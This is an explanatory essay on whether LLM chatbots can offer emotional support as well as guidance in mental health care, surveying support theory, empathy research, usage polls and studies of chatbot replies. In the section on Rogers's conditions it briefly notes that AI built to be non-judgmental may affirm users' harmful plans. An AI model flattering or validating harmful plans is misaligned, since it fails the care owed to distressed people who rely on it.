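# Can Large Language Models Give Emotional Support, or Only Guidance, in Mental Health Care?

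## Guidance and emotional support in mental health care

People in distress look for two kinds of help. Guidance is sound information and advice about what a condition is, which steps tend to help, and where to get care. Emotional support is rapport, comfort and being listened to. Many people now seek both from chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but people disagree about which kind these chatbots can give. One common view, the guidance-only claim, is that LLMs can give guidance but not emotional support.

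Suppose someone writes to a chatbot at two in the morning: "I snapped at my mother tonight. She has dementia. I feel like a monster." A reply that offers only guidance might read: "Agitation and repeated questions are common in dementia, and arguing tends to make them worse. When you feel your temper going, check that she is safe and leave the room for five minutes. Ask her doctor about respite care." This gives the carer an explanation, a technique and a source of help, which may make the next evening easier. But it doesn't address the carer's shame, and the carer could reasonably find it impersonal.

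A reply that offers only support might read: "That sounds like a horrible night, and you sound exhausted. It hurts this much because you love her. Tell me what happened, if you want to." This responds to the carer's shame and invites the carer to keep talking. But it contains no information, so the carer will face the mother's questions again tomorrow with no better plan. It also does nothing to check whether the mother is all right.

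### Types of social support

The distinction is older than chatbots. In the 1970s, researchers on stress wanted to know why some people stay well under strain that makes others ill, and one candidate was social support. House and Wells, in *Occupational Stress, Social Support and Health*, said that people have it when they have a relationship with one or more others that involves fairly frequent contact, strong positive feelings, and a perceived ability and willingness to give emotional or practical help in times of need. In 1981 the sociologist James House sorted the help itself into four types. Dunkel-Schetter, Folkman and Lazarus (1987), in *Correlates of Social Support Receipt*, give his list, which fits the carer's case as follows:

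- **Emotional** support is concern for the person, which House glossed as "liking, love, empathy". A friend who stays on the phone gives it.
- **Informational** support is information about the person's surroundings and circumstances, such as what dementia does to memory or how to apply for respite care.
- **Instrumental** support is goods or services. A sister who takes the mother for the weekend gives it.
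- **Appraisal** support is information that bears on how people judge themselves. Another carer might give it by saying that one lost temper does not make anyone a monster.

Guidance is mostly what House calls informational support. Appraisal support fits neither side of the divide neatly, because it is information whose main use is to relieve a feeling. The carer is asking for this kind of support. "I feel like a monster" is a self-judgement, and a true statement about how often carers lose patience would answer it. A source that can only inform may therefore be able to provide much of what people find comforting.

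Dunkel-Schetter and colleagues also tested whether the types of support differ in practice. They interviewed 75 married couples in California every month for six months about a recent stressful event and asked who had helped. Each person then rated the most helpful people on "information, suggestions and guidance", on tangible assistance, and on emotional support, with the question "How much did this person make you feel he or she cared?" Emotional support was most closely associated with the recipient's personality and values, practical aid with how the recipient saw the situation, and information with how the recipient was coping. The researchers took this as a sign that the types are distinct, though these correlations cannot show causation.

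House defined emotional support by what the helper has, such as liking, love and empathy, while Dunkel-Schetter and colleagues' question about caring measured what the recipient came away feeling. Between two people these usually go together, so a researcher could use one as a stand-in for the other. With a chatbot, one can be present without the other. Some later versions of House's list make this distinction less clear. In the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work of the International Labour Organization, emotional support covers empathy, caring and love but also "demonstrations of concern", which a program could arguably provide.

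In 1990 the psychologist Carolyn Cutrona proposed an optimal matching model, which specifies the type of support that best protects people after a given kind of stressful event. *Stressors Disclosed on Reddit by Caregivers of Older Adults and Social Support* (Huang, Timothy and Ho, 2025) explains the version she developed with Daniel Russell. This version separates "action-facilitating" support, meaning information and tangible aid that help remove the problem, from "nurturant" support, which helps the person bear it. The more control someone has over a problem, the more suitable action-facilitating support is. By this reasoning the carer needs both. Nobody can reverse the dementia or take back the quarrel, so comfort suits those, but the carer has some control over tomorrow evening, so advice is useful there.

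The evidence for matching support to people's needs is patchy, despite the idea's intuitive appeal. Goldsmith (2010), in *Reexamining Matching Models of Social Support*, observed that studies of the support people actually give have seldom found convincing evidence that it reduces the effects of stress. One explanation is that early studies treated bereaved, ill and unemployed people as if they all had the same needs. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* reports that messages that helped people reappraise what had happened lowered their distress, while emotional support had about the same effect as saying nothing. If that result holds generally, comforting words can be weak help whether they come from a person or a language model.

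Huang and colleagues studied carers like the one in the example, coding 737 posts and 3,446 comments from three Reddit forums for people who look after older relatives. In 37.9% of the posts, the carer described strain or conflict with the relative. The odds that a comment offered emotional support were 1.65 times as high when the post described the relative's illness or limitations, and the odds that it offered information were 1.75 times as high when the post described trouble with the daily tasks of care. This is roughly what matching would predict, although they also cite work showing that strangers online often reply without considering how much control the poster has. Much like messages from a chatbot, the comments gave advice and comfort, but only three in the whole sample offered tangible help.

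### Why mental health care needs both

Clinicians rely on both guidance and emotional support. Guidance includes psychoeducation, which means teaching patients about their condition and its treatment, and specific techniques such as breathing exercises or recording moods. Support includes rapport, which Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, made central to his approach by treating the therapist's empathy as a condition of change.

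The most influential account of how guidance and emotional support fit together comes from the psychologist Edward Bordin. *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (Bordin, 1979) extended an idea from psychoanalysis to every kind of therapy. The working alliance is the collaboration between the person who seeks change and the person who offers to help bring it about. It has three parts: agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a personal bond. If the carer went to a therapist, the two might agree that the goal is to get through the evenings without shouting, rather than to work out why the carer resents the mother. The task might be to write down what came just before each outburst. The bond would be the trust the carer needs to report the worst outbursts honestly.

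Bordin thought these parts depend on one another. He argued that a task works to the extent that the therapist can connect it vividly with the patient's own sense of what is wrong, and that the bond a therapy needs depends on what it asks of the patient. A therapist who gives the patient a form for recording daily behaviour builds a different kind of bond from one who shares their own feelings. Therapies that explore the more guarded parts of a person's inner life need deeper trust. Practical help can also strengthen the relationship. Bordin suspected that one group of social workers had succeeded in therapy with poor patients because they first made an effort to help with the patients' problems of getting by.

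He also proposed that the strength of the alliance matters more to the outcome than the choice of method, but admitted that there was little direct evidence at the time. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), who review later research in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, note that it gives the alliance a central place in therapy between people.

Bordin's account makes it hard to leave guidance to machines and comfort to humans. If technique works partly through the relationship, a chatbot that could not form a bond would also give less effective guidance, because a carer who does not trust it will probably not keep the record. And if agreeing on goals and tasks helps to build a bond, a chatbot that does this practical work well has already begun to build one.

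### From ELIZA to language models

People confided in computers long before computers could give sensible advice. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to reflect users' own words back to them. It might have replied to the carer's message with "How long have you felt like a monster?" ELIZA had no understanding of language or emotion, but *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* (Spichak, 2026) recounts that users credited it with empathy, and that Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The reaction alarmed him, and he later warned that people should never confuse such programs with human beings. Sceptics can still cite the episode as a reason to think that feeling understood is poor evidence of being understood, but it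 does not settle whether the secretary got anything of value from the conversation.

By contrast, developers train an LLM on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then tune it to answer questions and follow instructions. Bernaerts and colleagues call LLMs "enormous statistical language prediction machines", which describes how developers build them but not what the finished systems can do. Because LLMs respond to the details of a message, a current chatbot can give the carer either of the two replies, or a blend of them, without a script.

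Chatbots differ in purpose. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are for any task, from writing code to planning a holiday. Purpose-built chatbots are designed for mental health. Early ones such as Woebot and Wysa mostly followed decision trees, while Therabot, from Dartmouth College, is an LLM trained on the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour. Companion chatbots such as Replika offer an ongoing relationship with an artificial friend, partner or character. Much of the clinical research has studied purpose-built products, but most people who confide in a chatbot use a general-purpose one. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public about using chatbots for their mental health; 239 used ChatGPT and seven used Replika.

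### How many people use them

Published estimates of how many people use chatbots for this kind of help range from 4% to nearly half, largely because researchers asked different groups different questions. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of US adults. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* covers 584 adults who already used generative AI.

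| Survey | Who answered | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Ever using chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| KFF | US adults | Using AI in the past year for information or advice on mental health | 16% |
| KFF | US adults | Looking up symptoms or general information on a condition | 11% |
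| KFF | US adults | Getting advice or coping skills | 11% |
| KFF | US adults | Talking through personal concerns, as with a companion | 9% |
| *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* | Adults who use generative AI | Turning to it for emotional support or coping advice | 29.3% |

Most of these questions combine guidance with emotional support. Pew's 10% and the 29.3% would both include someone who asked ChatGPT for a breathing exercise and someone who talked to it about their grief. Only KFF asked about the two separately. It found that 16% had used AI for their mental health. More than half of them, or 9% of respondents, had used it to talk things through, which is within the three-point margin of error of the 11% who had looked up symptoms. Many Americans who use chatbots for their mental health therefore use them for conversation as well as information, but KFF's question does not show whether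 the conversation comforted them.

Other estimates differ for similar reasons. Bernaerts and colleagues cite estimates that 24% of a US sample had used LLMs for mental health support, 35% of another used AI tools for it at least weekly, and nearly 49% of people with an ongoing psychological condition had done so. Records of conversations give much smaller numbers. Of about a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. These figures can all be right, because surveys count people and logs count conversations. Someone who turns to a chatbot for support once and uses it for work emails the rest of the year would count as a user in a survey, but that one conversation would be a tiny fraction of a log.

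Younger and more distressed people are more likely to use chatbots this way. In KFF's poll, 28% of adults under 30 had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over. Among uninsured adults the share was 30%, compared with 14% of insured adults. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, the share rose to 47.0% among people in severe distress. Almost one in five adolescents use chatbots for mental health advice, according to Gotkine (2026) in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*. Cost and access explain only part of this. Of the 73 Belgian students Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed, 63% chose chatbots because they are always available and 46.6% because they found it easier to talk to one than to a real person. More than half had been in psychological treatment at some point, and most of those had not told their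 therapist about the chatbot.

*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 39% of US adults think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they help. The figures were 36% and 17% for depression, and 29% and 22% for stress, with around three in ten unsure in each case. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most but were also the most negative about using them for loneliness, with 49% saying they do more harm than good.

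### The guidance-only claim

The claim that chatbots can give guidance but not emotional support is familiar, but there is less evidence that the public believes it than that familiarity suggests. *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) surveyed 1,155 people at a university and a nationally representative sample of 651 adults. Both groups rated human therapists above AI chatbots on emotional support, which fits the claim. But they also rated therapists higher on teaching coping, relationship and educational skills, which is guidance. Chatbots rated better on cost. Respondents could think therapists are better at both kinds of help and still think chatbots can provide some of each.

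Some professionals take the opposite view, that chatbots can easily offer comfort but are dangerous as a source of guidance. Spichak quotes the chief executive of the American Psychological Association as saying that chatbots seem "readily available to offer users support and validation", but that their ability to guide someone safely through a crisis is "limited and unpredictable".

Stated as an argument, the guidance-only claim has three premises:

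1. A language model can give guidance.
2. Emotional support requires something more than suitable words.
3. A language model lacks that something.

It follows that a language model can give guidance but cannot give emotional support. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Whether models can give guidance is an empirical question about accuracy and safety, and the psychologists' warning about crises is directly relevant to it. The rest of the argument depends on what the "something more" is, and its defenders do not all mean the same thing by it.

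Some hold that emotional support requires the helper to share the other person's distress, or at least care how things turn out. Whether a model can give support then depends on what goes on inside it. Others hold that support requires another person, whose attention counts because they too have a life and could have given that attention elsewhere. If so, no improvement to the model would help, because it would still not be a person. A third possibility is that support is whatever leaves the recipient feeling heard, meaning listened to, understood and accepted. Researchers can then test the claim that models cannot give emotional support by asking recipients, and it may turn out to be false.

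The guidance-only claim is also stronger than the claim that chatbots comfort people less well than humans do. Ratings of chatbots' replies could support or weaken the second claim, but they wouldn't refute someone who thinks that support has to come from a person. Suppose the carer reads the comforting reply, cries, feels less alone and gets some sleep. A defender of the guidance-only claim can accept all of that and say that the carer found comfort, as people do in songs, but that nobody gave them support. An opponent will answer that comfort and relief are the whole point of support. House's definition, which includes liking, love and empathy, favours the defender. Dunkel-Schetter and colleagues asked couples whether the helper had made them feel cared for, which favours the opponent.

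## What counts as emotional support

Whether the carer who cried over a chatbot's reply and then slept had received emotional support depends on what the term means. People use it in three ways, usually without saying which:

- On the **recipient account**, someone has received emotional support if they feel heard.
- On the **behaviour account**, emotional support is a set of acts, such as paying attention, reflecting back what the person said, and validating their feelings.
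- On the **provider account**, it has to come from someone who understands the person and cares about them.

The accounts agree that a good friend on the phone gives emotional support. They disagree only when something is missing, such as care behind the words or a listener.

### Feeling heard

Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023), in *Feeling heard*, define feeling heard as the feeling that one's communication is met with attention, empathy, respect and a spirit of mutual understanding. They add "voice", the sense that one can say what one wants to. The carer would feel heard by a sister if they could admit to shouting, if the sister put down what she was doing, tried to see the evening from the carer's side and did not judge, and if both came away with the same idea of what had gone wrong. In surveys of 194 Dutch adults and then 1,000 people in the United States, these components correlated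 so strongly that the researchers treat feeling heard as one thing and measure it with eight questions.

All of this concerns what the speaker perceives, but Roos and colleagues also write that there should be "someone receiving the communication". A convincing chatbot could be enough if the speaker only has to believe that someone is listening. If someone really has to be there, the recipient account includes a condition from the provider account.

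The usual argument for starting with the recipient is that theories of empathy have focused too much on the person giving it. *What LLMpathy can tell us about received empathy* makes this argument using LLMs, which it describes as devoid of emotions yet able to produce text that makes people feel heard. "Received empathy" is empathy as the recipient perceives it, and it depends partly on the recipient, including their wish to protect their self-esteem. For example, a carer who is proud of coping might hear "you sound exhausted" as criticism.

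The giver and the recipient can disagree about how much empathy was shown. Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues (2020), in *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, asked 41 women with incurable breast cancer and their oncologists how much empathy the oncologist had shown in a consultation. The patients' average rating was 85 out of 100 and the oncologists' was 62, and the two sets of ratings barely correlated (r = 0.12). Patients who perceived more empathy were less anxious and distressed afterwards and more satisfied, while the oncologists' ratings predicted none of these outcomes. This is some evidence that the recipient's view is the one that matters, but the patients reported both the empathy and the outcomes, so those who felt relieved may have rated their oncologist's empathy higher. The study also does not test whether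 caring makes a difference, because the oncologists rated how much empathy they had expressed, not how much they cared.

### Supportive acts

Researchers who study the language of support need features they can identify in a text. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) list ten such "tactics" in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. A supportive reply can express the writer's own reaction, encourage, validate, paraphrase, ask questions, help the person see the situation differently, share a similar experience, offer help, give information or give advice.

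Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, use a shorter list. The helper should encourage the person to say more, validate their emotions and show understanding. The helper should not dismiss the emotions, turn the conversation to themselves or give unsolicited advice. This list treats unsolicited advice as a mistake, while the other counts advice as an expression of empathy. The lists are compatible if advice is empathic when the person wants it, but then its wording alone isn't enough to judge it.

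Kumar and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that supportive acts are a skill in their own right. They asked 968 US adults to comfort an LLM playing someone with a trouble such as a lost job or a death in the family. Between conversations, some participants received feedback from an AI coach that taught them what to say, without trying to make them feel more. Their scores rose by 0.98 standard deviations. LLMs did the scoring, but 150 human raters largely agreed with them about which conversations were more empathic.

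Results from therapy give less support to a simple behaviour account. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) combined 43 samples and found almost no relation between whether therapists reflected back what clients said and how effective the therapy was. It concludes that timing, delivery and adjustment are critical. If the carer admits feeling ashamed and the therapist replies "It sounds like you're tired", the therapist has reflected something back but missed the shame. A plausible behaviour account has to include noticing such mistakes and correcting them.

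### The parts of empathy

The provider account requires someone who understands and cares, and people call both of these empathy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes an effort by the psychologists Davis, Konrath, Breithaupt and others to fix the vocabulary. They identify two mistakes. The "jingle fallacy" is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name, and the "jangle fallacy" is to give one thing several names. They would keep "empathy" as an umbrella term, an "empathy universe", and use narrower terms for research claims. Three of these correspond to the parts that psychologists most often separate:

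- **Cognitive empathy** is understanding what another person thinks or feels. Davis and his co-authors call it perspective taking. The carer's sister has it if she works out that the shame is about the shouting, not about being tired.
- **Affective empathy** is sharing the feeling, which they call vicarious affect. The sister has it if hearing about the evening makes her feel wretched too.
- **Empathic concern** is wanting the other person to be better off, which they call sympathy or compassion. The sister has it if she wants the carer to stop suffering.

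Understanding, concern and shared feeling can each occur without the others. A con artist may understand a victim's fears thoroughly without wishing the victim well. A nurse can want to calm a frightened patient without feeling frightened. The nurse example suggests that emotional support does not require shared feeling, and the provider account as stated here requires only understanding and concern. Some people hold a stricter version that also requires shared feeling, and the objection that LLMs feel nothing applies most directly to that version.

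Neither researchers nor the public agree on what "empathy" means, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Two people who disagree about whether ChatGPT has empathy may therefore mean different things by the word.

Engineers who train models to be supportive have to turn all this into a score. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rates a model's replies from three perspectives: the supporter's (inner resonance and its expression), the seeker's (how the message comes across emotionally) and a bystander's (the whole exchange). In a blinded user study, people preferred the resulting replies 70% of the time. The system seems to combine the three accounts, but it can only estimate inner resonance from text, so in practice it judges the provider's inner state by behaviour.

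### Rogers's conditions for change

Carl Rogers set out the classic account of what a therapist must offer in 1957, when he proposed six conditions that he considered both necessary and sufficient for therapeutic change. Rogers (1959), in *The Theory of Psychotherapy*, restated them as follows:

1. Two people are in contact.
2. One of them, the client, is in a state of "incongruence", which leaves them vulnerable or anxious. Their experience conflicts with their picture of themselves.
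3. The therapist is "congruent" in the relationship, meaning that what they show matches what they feel.
4. The therapist experiences unconditional positive regard for the client, which is acceptance that does not depend on what the client says or does.
5. The therapist experiences an empathic understanding of how things look to the client.
6. The client perceives the regard and the understanding, at least to a minimal degree.

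Conditions 3 to 5 describe the therapist, and Rogers defined two of them by what the therapist experiences, as in the provider account. Condition 6 is about the client, as in the recipient account. Rogers required both, so regard is not enough if the client never notices it or only imagines it. He gave behaviour a smaller role, writing in the 1957 paper that reflecting feelings was not essential to therapy, although it could help convey the therapist's understanding. He would have predicted the weak results for reflections in Elliott and colleagues' meta-analysis.

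According to a summary by UCSB Technology Management, Fares Ahmad and Nelson Phillips apply Rogers's six conditions to AI. They conclude that AI does well on the client's perception, since many users experience it as accepting and empathic. Congruence is doubtful because AI tools have no internal state for their words to match, unless congruence only means being consistent and transparent. They think AI excels at unconditional positive regard because developers design it to be non-judgmental, although it may then affirm harmful plans. But Rogers required the therapist to experience this regard, so a chatbot that never criticises meets the condition only if behaving as if it had regard is enough.

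Research on human therapy supports the condition about perception more clearly than the ones about the therapist. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, combined 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found that empathy predicted outcome moderately well (r = 0.28, d = 0.58). Ratings of perceived empathy, whether from clients, observers or therapists, predicted outcome better than tests of how accurately the therapist understood the client. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which the patient's perception predicted outcome better than the therapist's or an observer's. However, human therapists who seem to care usually do care, so these correlations cannot isolate the effect of appearing to care.

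### Six hard cases

The accounts are easiest to compare in cases where some of the usual ingredients of emotional support are present and others are missing. The table shows what each account implies about whether the person received emotional support.

| Case | Recipient account | Behaviour account | Provider account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bored therapist who says all the right things | Yes, if the client feels heard | Yes | No |
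| A kind helpline volunteer who reads from a script | Depends on the caller | Only if a script can be responsive enough | Yes, if the volunteer understands the caller |
| A loving friend who says the wrong thing | No, if the person feels unheard | No | Yes, if the friend understands |
| A diary | Only if the writer feels heard | No | No |
| A pet | Yes, if the owner feels heard | Partly, since it may attend | No, unless caring is enough |
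| A comforting letter, later found to be machine-written | Yes, at least until the discovery | Yes | Not from the writer |

The bored therapist is a difficult case for the provider account. Suppose a client feels understood for the first time and recovers over a year of sessions, while the therapist thinks about lunch. On the provider account, this client received no emotional support, although another client who heard the same words from an attentive therapist did. That view is defensible, because most people would want to know if their therapist was bored, and the client might feel cheated on finding out. But it implies that a person can lack emotional support without any sign of it in the conversation or in how they feel.

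The scripted volunteer has the opposite problem, since the concern is real but the words are standard. Gueorguieva and colleagues show that standard words can still come across well. They compared how three LLMs and people with a psychology background replied to 101 Reddit posts. The LLMs tended to paraphrase and validate first, then give advice and information. One template built on this pattern matched 83% to 90% of LLM replies, while the human replies were more varied. Raters still found the LLM replies more empathic; GPT-4 Turbo averaged 4.18 and the human writers 3.71. These ratings are of single messages, though, so they do not show how the formula would feel to someone who heard it every week on a helpline.

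The loving friend might say, "At least your mother still knows who you are." Kumar and colleagues found that such failures are common. People's ratings of their own general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how well their messages conveyed empathy. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown understanding well, while the LLM judges thought 9% had. The researchers call this a "silent empathy effect" and note that advice and talk about oneself often come from a sincere wish to help. A defender of the provider account could say that the friend cares but does not understand. But if the friend understands perfectly and only chooses the words badly, then on that account the carer has received emotional support and feels worse for it. It seems more natural to say that the friend tried to give support and failed, which means that support has to reach the person. The friend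 may still succeed, because Kumar and colleagues observe that recipients tend to be generous, and noticing the intention to comfort may be enough.

A diary can bring relief without making the writer feel heard, so the recipient account does not have to count it as emotional support. If someone writes to the diary as a confidant and does feel heard, only a requirement that somebody really be listening would exclude it. A dog that lies against its owner may be attached to the owner even though it does not understand what a diagnosis of dementia means. A chatbot can follow the story and reply to it, but people doubt whether it cares. Someone who counts the dog because it is fond of its owner can consistently exclude the chatbot, but someone who counts the dog because the owner feels heard must also count a chatbot whose user feels heard.

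Finally, suppose the carer gets a moving letter from an old friend and learns a month later that a chatbot wrote it. The words are the same, so the answer on the behaviour account does not change. On the provider account, the chatbot never gave any support, though the friend who sent the letter may have cared. On the recipient account, the carer received support for a month, and it is unclear whether the discovery only ends that support or also undoes it.

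*AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, reports that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human writing, but rate a text as less empathic when they believe it came from AI. In the experiments in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, readers found replies less supportive even if they only suspected that an AI had helped a human write them. The preference for human sources came mainly from replies that stressed shared emotion and care. People may take "I feel for you" as a claim about the sender, which can be false. These findings suggest that many recipients care who provides the support, but they don't show that the comfort people felt before learning the source was worthless.

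### Whether guidance and support can be separated

In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt the guidance-only claim's assumption that guidance and emotional support are separate. For four weeks, they followed 25 patients in China who were using LLMs to manage conditions ranging from migraine to cancer. The patients wrote 587 diary entries about consulting LLMs, clinicians or both, and then gave interviews. All of them reported emotional support from LLMs, and more than half of the daily entries mentioned it.

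Much of the comfort came from information. One patient was anxious about her dizziness. The LLM suggested low blood pressure as a possible cause and explained why it happens, how to relieve it and when to see a doctor, and she wrote that this made her feel "respected and guided". Another patient, who was about to have an operation under general anaesthetic, asked about the preparations, risks and aftercare, and felt much more at ease. She wrote that her friends might comfort her with kind words, but the LLM also gave her very specific advice. Cao and colleagues call this "knowledge buffering", because knowing what to expect reduced patients' anxiety.

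Information could also make things worse. A patient with an ear infection was alarmed to read that it could affect her cranial nerves. She also found the LLM insincere, like a "player" who repeats the same lines to everyone. Another patient, already feeling ill and impatient, felt worse after a rambling answer. The study is also limited because its patients were mostly young women who already used LLMs, and most had physical illnesses. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the relief the LLMs caused.

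Even so, the patient with dizziness is a problem for anyone who accepts the recipient account but defends the guidance-only claim. Respect is one component of feeling heard, and she got it from an explanation. If a model can give good guidance, it can sometimes give this kind of support by doing so. A defender of the provider account can reply that guidance reassured her, as a good leaflet might have. On the behaviour account, the answer depends on whether explaining something counts as a supportive act, and Gueorguieva and colleagues include information and advice among their ten tactics.

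In *From Dyads to Groups*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) distinguish emotional support as a type of message, such as an expression of care, from emotional support as the goal of relieving someone's distress. Information is not emotional support in the first sense, but it can relieve distress. The researchers tested the two types of message with 245 participants and analysed data from 215. Each participant recalled an upsetting conflict and a frightening worry, and discussed them with two AI agents. The researchers set up both agents to focus on emotions, both on information, or one on each, and gave another group two agents with no set type. Participants rated each agent higher on the kind of support it was set up to give, so they could tell the two kinds apart.

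Participants seemed to prefer having both emotional and informational support. On a seven-point scale of how much better and more able to cope they felt, the averages were 5.01 and 4.90 for the two mixed pairs, 4.82 for the pair with no set type, 4.59 for two emotional agents and 4.30 for two informational ones. Hu and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that the mix matters, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.087), so the order could be due to chance. The results for how connected people felt to the agents were clearer. Compared with the pair with no set type, connection was about 0.8 points lower with two emotional agents and 1.2 points lower with two informational ones.

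People can feel as supported by a human helper who focuses on solutions as by one who focuses on emotions. In the therapy role-plays described in *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, therapists rated their own empathy higher when they focused on emotions than when they focused on solutions. Clients' ratings of the therapists' empathy did not differ significantly, and their ratings of the personal bond were almost identical (4.44 and 4.45). *Feeling Heard: Experiences of Listening (or Not) at Work*, which collected people's stories about their workplaces, reports that attention alone was usually not enough to make them feel heard. They also wanted a reasonable attempt to meet their need, such as immediate advice or a colleague who kept checking in for weeks. An employee who asks for time off to look after a parent and gets only sympathy is likely to feel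 unheard.

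## How well language models give guidance

The evidence that language models can give guidance is mixed, though people rarely dispute this first premise of the guidance-only claim. LLMs explain conditions and treatments clearly, but in several studies they were better at sounding empathetic than at tailoring advice to the individual.

Suppose the carer asks a chatbot how to get through tomorrow evening without shouting. Good guidance would be accurate and follow clinical guidelines. It would also depend on facts the carer has not mentioned, so the chatbot should ask questions first. If the mother became agitated only this week, she may have an infection and need a doctor. The advice would also have to suit the household. For example, leaving the room for five minutes is a bad idea if the mother tends to turn on the stove. If the carer admitted to hitting her, or to thinking about suicide,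 the chatbot would need to recognise the danger and deal with it first.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller list of 17 common features of good care, drawn from ten documents that guide therapists in the United States and Britain, including ethics codes, treatment guidelines and therapy manuals. The features include explaining the risks and benefits of a treatment, challenging a client's thinking where appropriate, and sending a client to hospital when necessary. The list also includes empathy and the alliance between therapist and client, so a chatbot that only gave correct information would fall short of professional standards.

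### Advice in a single reply

LLMs seem to be strongest at explaining things. EMJ's *Can AI Match Human Therapists in Mental Healthcare?* summarises a systematic review that found them most proficient at psychoeducation. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared licensed therapists' answers to 90 questions from a public forum with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. In the study, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers without being told that LLMs had written some of them. Both groups found the LLMs' answers clearer, but the therapists were reluctant to recommend LLMs for anything beyond general information, often because they worried about incorrect or harmful content.

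Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, scored guidance and empathy separately. Nine LLMs each replied to 500 messages from counselling datasets, with instructions to act as a supportive licensed psychiatrist who offers clear guidance. Two co-authors with psychiatric training then rated all 4,500 replies from 1 to 5 on six attributes, without knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers group three attributes as "cognitive support" and three as "affective resonance", meaning emotional attunement.

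| Attribute | Group | Average of nine models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Cognitive support | 3.80 | 4.43 |
| Informativeness | Cognitive support | 4.11 | 4.72 |
| Safety | Cognitive support | 4.89 | 4.99 |
| Empathy | Affective resonance | 4.03 | 4.38 |
| Helpfulness | Affective resonance | 4.06 | 4.70 |
| Interpretation | Affective resonance | 4.85 | 4.98 |

Badawi and colleagues conclude that LLMs have a "cognitive-affective gap", because they are reliable on information and safety but inconsistent on emotion. Guidance had the lowest average score of the six attributes, however, so this gap does not match the claim that LLMs can give only guidance. The gap also depends on how the attributes are grouped. If interpretation counts as affective, as in the paper's table, the two groups average about 4.3 each and there is no gap. In their discussion, the researchers instead count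 interpretation as a cognitive strength, which gives averages of 4.4 for cognitive support and 4.0 for affective resonance.

The three strongest models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) scored higher on guidance than on empathy. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored the same on both, and the other five, all small open models, scored higher on empathy. More capable models may therefore fit the guidance-only claim better than the averages suggest. GPT-4o scored only 0.05 points higher on guidance than on empathy, but its guidance was more consistent, with 8.4% of its replies scoring 3 or lower on guidance and 14.4% on empathy.

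### Asking before advising

A therapist who heard the carer's story would probably ask what happened just before the shouting. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues tested whether chatbots do the same. They wrote two scripts, one about a relationship problem and one about a person with depression and social anxiety who later mentions suicidal thoughts. In May 2024 they sent the scripted messages to chatbots including GPT-4, Pi and Replika, and 17 licensed therapists wrote replies to the same messages.

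Scholich and colleagues found that, on average, therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions, while chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. The chatbots also wrote more, about 1,415 words to the therapists' 393, and reassured the client more often, 1.6 times to the therapists' 0.2. The researchers concluded that general-purpose chatbots are unsuitable as therapists, partly because they give so much directive advice after asking so little.

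The study's method may explain some of the difference. Typing a long reply takes effort for a therapist but not for a chatbot. The client's next message was also the same whatever the helper asked, so the study could not show whether the therapists' questions would have led to better advice.

Newer models show a similar tendency, but it varies a lot between them. Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, sent 54 simulated messages about everyday emotional difficulties to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026. Of the 162 replies, 89.5% acknowledged or validated the person's feelings and 84.6% suggested ways to handle them, but only 35.2% asked a question or invited the person to reflect. Claude did this in about two-thirds of its replies and Gemini in fewer than one in ten. This gap suggests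 that developers can influence how much a chatbot asks. The researchers looked only at first replies, so they didn't count questions a model might have asked after first giving advice.

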